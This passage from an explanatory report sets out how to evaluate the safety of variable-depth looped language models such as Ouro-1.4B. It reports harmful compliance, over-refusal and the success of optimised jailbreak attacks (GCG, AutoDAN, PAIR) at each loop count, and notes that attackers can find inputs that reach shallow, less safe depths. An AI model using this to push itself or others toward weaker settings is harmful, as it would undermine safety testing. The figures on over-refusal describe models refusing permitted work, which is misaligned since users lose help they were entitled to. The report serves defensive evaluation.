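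| Safety by depth | Harmful compliance and over-refusal, with counts and intervals | A depth can look safe only because the model refuses nearly everything there |
| Ability by depth | The score on at least one ordinary task | A model that can't answer anything gives little harmful help |
| Summary | The weighted average beside the worst permitted depth | An average can hide a rare but dangerous depth |
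| Broken answers | Their share at each depth, and how the evaluator counted them | They can change both the failure count and the number of answers scored |
| Attacks | Success at each depth, the depth at which the attacker built the prompts, and the number of tries | The safest depth for plain requests can be among the worst under attack |
| Serving configuration | Numerical precision, cache layout, load, sampling settings and depth during prefill | Each of these can change the answers at the same loop count |
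| Retest conditions | The changes after which the results no longer hold | An operator can change a setting without telling users |

A safety report should list the loop count separately because parameter counts don't show it. Artificial Analysis counts 5.4 billion active parameters in Inkling 2 Mini, but only 3.1 billion unique weights per text token. Neither figure alone shows that the model runs its middle layers three times.

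A new model has no live traffic, so the developer has to estimate the depth mix from a trial, label it as an estimate and replace it later. Depth logs contain no text, so an operator can publish the mix without exposing anyone's prompts. For harmful compliance, the relevant mix is the mix among harmful requests. These are rare in ordinary traffic, but an operator whose filter flags them can log their depths separately.

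### A partly completed report for Ouro-1.4B

Two papers contain much of what such a report would need for Ouro-1.4B. The figures below come from Azizi and colleagues, except those for the optimised attacks, which come from Wang and colleagues. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

| | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benchmark prompts | missing | missing | missing | missing |
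| Share of live traffic | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Harmful compliance, coherent answers | 27.0% (41 of 152) | 23.6% (54 of 229) | 11.7% (28 of 240) | 7.9% (19 of 240) |
| Interval | 21–35% | 19–29% | 8–16% | 5–12% |
| Broken answers to harmful prompts | 41.5% | 11.9% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Over-refusal (counts missing) | 40.0% | 15.1% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Maths accuracy, 120 problems | 43.3% | 70.0% | 71.7% | 78.3% |
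| Interval | 35–52% | 61–77% | 63–79% | 70–85% |
| Success of optimised attacks | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Broken answers under those attacks | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Over-refusal with two jailbreak templates | missing | missing | missing | 16.7% and 13.4% |

For plain requests, harmful compliance is highest at one loop, at 27.0%. Calculating the weighted average requires the share of prompts that exit at each depth, but Azizi and colleagues publish only mean exit loops, such as 1.86 on harmful prompts at the lowest threshold. Based on the forced-depth rates, any mix of depths with that mean would give a harmful compliance rate between 20% and 24%, but the forced-depth rates probably overstate the risk with the gate on. Measuring harmful compliance with the gate on would show the actual rate, but the paper gives only the refusal gap for those runs.

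The attack row can't be compared with the rows above it, because the two teams used different prompts and judges. The serving configuration is also incomplete. Azizi and colleagues report 16-bit precision but don't describe the cache layout or test the model under load.

### Choosing an acceptance rule

A developer or regulator has to turn these numbers into a decision. Let $p_d$ be harmful compliance at depth $d$, $w_d$ the share of harmful requests at that depth, and $P$ the set of permitted depths. A rule can limit the average, the worst depth, or both:

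$$\sum_{d \in P} w_d\, p_d \leq A, \qquad \max_{d \in P}\, p_d \leq B$$

The average failure rate is the better estimate of how often users get harmful help. Evaluators can also measure it more precisely than the rate at the worst depth, which chance tends to inflate. However, a limit of $A$ on the average allows a depth that handles a share $w$ of harmful requests to fail at any rate up to $A/w$. If $A$ is 5%, a depth that handles 2% of harmful requests could help with all of them and add only two percentage points to the average.

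A limit on the attack success rate at the worst depth also holds for the average under every mix of depths, because an average can't exceed its largest component. A developer who compares only averages can also pick the model with the more dangerous worst depth. Wang and colleagues' tests of SafeBridge, their repair for Ouro, include an example. When they removed the part of the training loss that emphasises weak loops, the attack success rate was 6.75% on average and 18.42% at the worst depth. When they instead removed the part that trains the loops equally, the average was higher, at 9.13%, but the rate at the worst depth was only 15.33%.

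One objection is that a rarely used depth shouldn't block a release. If only one harmful request in a thousand uses that depth, even a 60% failure rate there adds only 0.06 percentage points to the average failure rate, and withholding the model could deprive many people of a useful product. The usual reply is that a rare depth can become common, because an operator can lower the exit threshold and an attacker might deliberately find inputs that reach that depth, as researchers have done with other early-exit models.

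The developer can often avoid this dispute by blocking the depth instead of the release. A rare depth saves little computation overall, so blocking it adds little. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with the invented benchmark mix used earlier, in which 10% of inputs run one or two loops, a minimum of three loops would lower the worst rate of harmful compliance from 62.2% to 5.4% and the average from 6.8% to 4.4%. The mean loop count would rise from 3.48 to 3.60, which is about 3% more computation. With the cost-saving mix, the same minimum would need 34% more computation, because one and two loops are not rare in that mix.

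Blocking a depth works only if the developer can enforce the block. A company that serves its own model can enforce it in software. When a developer publishes the weights and documents a loop setting, other operators will choose the value, so the limit on the worst depth should cover every documented value.

A sensible rule sets a strict limit for the average and a somewhat looser one for the worst permitted depth. It compares the upper end of each interval with the limit, so that a model can't pass by luck on a small sample. It also sets separate limits for attacks and over-refusal, because a depth that passes one test may fail another. Suppose the limits for Ouro-1.4B were a generous 15% on plain requests and 50% under optimised attack. The model would pass the first limit only at four loops and the second only at one or two. No depth would pass both, so the developer would have to repair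 the model.

### Which tests to keep when the budget is small

Testing every combination of two numerical precisions, two cache layouts and five depth settings (four forced depths and the gate) takes 20 runs. At 580 prompts per run, including the maths problems, that is 11,600 answers before any attack. The evaluator can instead run all five depth settings on the configuration that users have, then run only the gate and the forced depth that did worst there on the other three configurations. This takes 11 runs and 6,380 answers. It could miss a case in which a different cache layout makes another depth the worst, so the report should mark the missing combinations as untested.

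For models with many possible depths, the evaluator can start with widely spaced ones, as Azizi and colleagues did with Huginn. After standard safety training, Huginn's harmful compliance was 19.4% at four loops and 4.0% at eight. If the limit were 10%, the lowest acceptable loop count would probably be between five and eight. Testing six loops and then either five or seven would find it, as long as safety improves steadily over that range. Ouro's irregular results are a reason to check the neighbouring depths before setting a minimum.

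With optimised attacks, searching for prompts takes most of the computation. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, GCG compares 512 candidate suffixes at each of up to 2,000 steps, or up to about a million per search. AutoDAN scores up to 6,400 candidate prompts per request. PAIR tries at most 25 rewrites per request but also runs an attacker model and a judge. Testing an existing prompt at another depth only requires generating one more answer.

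It therefore makes sense to reduce the number of searches before the number of depths. An evaluator could run PAIR and the fixed templates at every permitted depth, but run GCG searches only at the most used depth and the depth where PAIR succeeded most often. The evaluator should still test every finished prompt at all permitted depths. This plan gives less assurance than the full grid because GCG may succeed most often at a different depth from PAIR.

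### Changes that require a retest

The size of the retest depends on what the change can affect:

| Change | What it can affect | Smallest adequate retest |
|---|---|---|
| Exit threshold, within the tested depths | The depth mix | Log depths again, recalculate the average and run the harmful and harmless prompts with the gate on |
| Loop count or minimum depth, outside the tested range | All behaviour at the new depth | Run every test, including attacks, at that depth |
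| New gate in a looped model | Which inputs get which depth | Repeat the gated tests, with and without attacks |
| New router in a layer-skipping model | Which layers run for each token | Repeat the whole evaluation |
| Fewer experts per token, or new expert routing | The computation at the same depth | Repeat the plain and attack tests at the default setting |
| Lower numerical precision (quantisation) | Answers at every depth, and possibly exit decisions | Repeat the full depth sweep |
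| New cache layout or serving software | The computation at the same loop count | Run the same prompts at the default and worst depths |
| Different users or uses | The depth mix and the kinds of request | Log depths again and recalculate the average |

Per-depth results make some retests much smaller. If the operator of a looped model changes only the threshold, evaluators can use the existing per-depth rates to make a first estimate of the new average once they know the new mix of depths. With only the old average, they would have to repeat the evaluation.

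Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory. Azizi and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantisation and pruning changed measures of trustworthiness much more than a measure of how well the model predicted text. They also cite models that researchers built so that quantisation alone would change their safety behaviour. In a looped model, rounding errors from each loop carry into the next, so the effect of quantisation may differ between depths. Rounding can also change the depth itself. If the threshold is 0.5 and rounding moves the gate's cumulative stopping probability from 0.49 to 0.51, the token stops one loop earlier.

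Operators may have a choice of several versions of the same model. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026), the developer ships Inkling 2 Mini in a mixture of two low-precision formats. Unsloth's *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF* offers it in other formats, including a 4-bit one. Operators who serve Unsloth's version should test that version, even though the model's loop count is fixed at three.

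The original release also includes a drafter, a small model that proposes several tokens for the main model to check. If the main model's check is exact, the drafter shouldn't change how likely each answer is. An operator can test this with a few dozen prompts and should run a full retest only if the answers differ by more than ordinary numerical noise.

### What the EU code and current model cards cover

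The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has no measure that mentions loops, layers or computation depth. The code is voluntary and meant for developers whose models pose systemic risk. It would cover a frontier model with variable depth, but it almost certainly doesn't cover the small open models in this field. The Commission begins enforcement on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

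Several provisions apply indirectly to models with variable depth. Under one recital, developers should consider "the computing resources available at inference time" because these can affect how well safety measures work. Developers must also send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the model's architecture and the versions on the market, including how their risks differ. The report must compare scores "across the model versions, and across the evaluation settings", and a table of results by depth would fit well there. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would fail, and the conditions for retesting belong in that list.

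Developers set their own acceptance criteria under the European Commission's code, but they have to justify them and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for uncertainties such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities. A developer who allows a model to run at untested depths would have good reason to make the margin larger.

The rule on updates fits variable depth less well. Its example of a change that can require a new report is an "increase in inference compute", but the clearest loss of refusals in Ouro comes from running fewer loops. The general wording covers any material change in a model's capabilities or tendencies, so a harmful reduction in loops should still count. If a deliberate change triggers an update, the developer must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

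Two other provisions could leave a shallow, unsafe setting undetected. Developers must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the model runs only one loop for 2% of its answers, five random samples have a 90% chance of including none of those answers. For monitoring after release, outside evaluators get access to the most capable version and the one with the fewest safety measures. A setting that runs two loops and refuses fewer requests may be neither of these versions. Evaluators should ask for control over the loop count and for samples from every depth.

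An appendix covers elicitation, the methods evaluators use to bring out a model's abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), these methods must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, and one example is "adapting test-time compute". For a looped model, this would support testing dangerous capabilities at the highest loop count a misuser could select.

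The public may see much less than the AI Office does. The European Commission's code requires developers to publish only a summary of the report, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary need only describe the results at a high level, so outsiders can't count on seeing results by depth.

Model cards, the documents developers publish with their models, often report capability in more detail than safety. Inkling, an earlier model from Thinking Machines Lab, has an adjustable reasoning effort. Raschka notes that all its benchmark results use an effort setting of 0.99, though the release also shows how performance on a coding benchmark changes with effort. NVIDIA's *Inkling*, a model card for the version NVIDIA hosts, also gives the safety results at 0.99. Thinking Machines Lab set a better precedent by running sabotage tests on its variable-loop research model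 at different loop counts.

### Questions to ask about a single number

Suppose a developer reports only that a model gave harmful help on 2% of 500 harmful prompts, which is ten failures. A reader can ask:

1. At what depth did the model run? If every prompt ran at full depth, the 2% doesn't apply to any shallower setting.
2. Who can change the depth, and did the evaluator test the lowest and highest values that they can choose?
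3. How many of the 500 prompts reached the rarest depth? If 25 did, all ten failures could have come from them, and the failure rate there would be 40%.
4. What would the overall rate be if most traffic moved to the worst permitted depth?
5. How many harmless prompts did the model refuse at each depth, and did those prompts resemble the harmful ones in style?
6. How many answers were broken, and did the evaluator discard them or count them as harmless? If 100 of the 500 were broken and counted as harmless, the rate among usable answers would be 2.5%.
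7. Did anyone attack the model, and did the attacker search for prompts at the depth that users get?
8. Did the test use the same precision, cache layout and exit threshold as today's service, and did the model read the prompts at the same depth?
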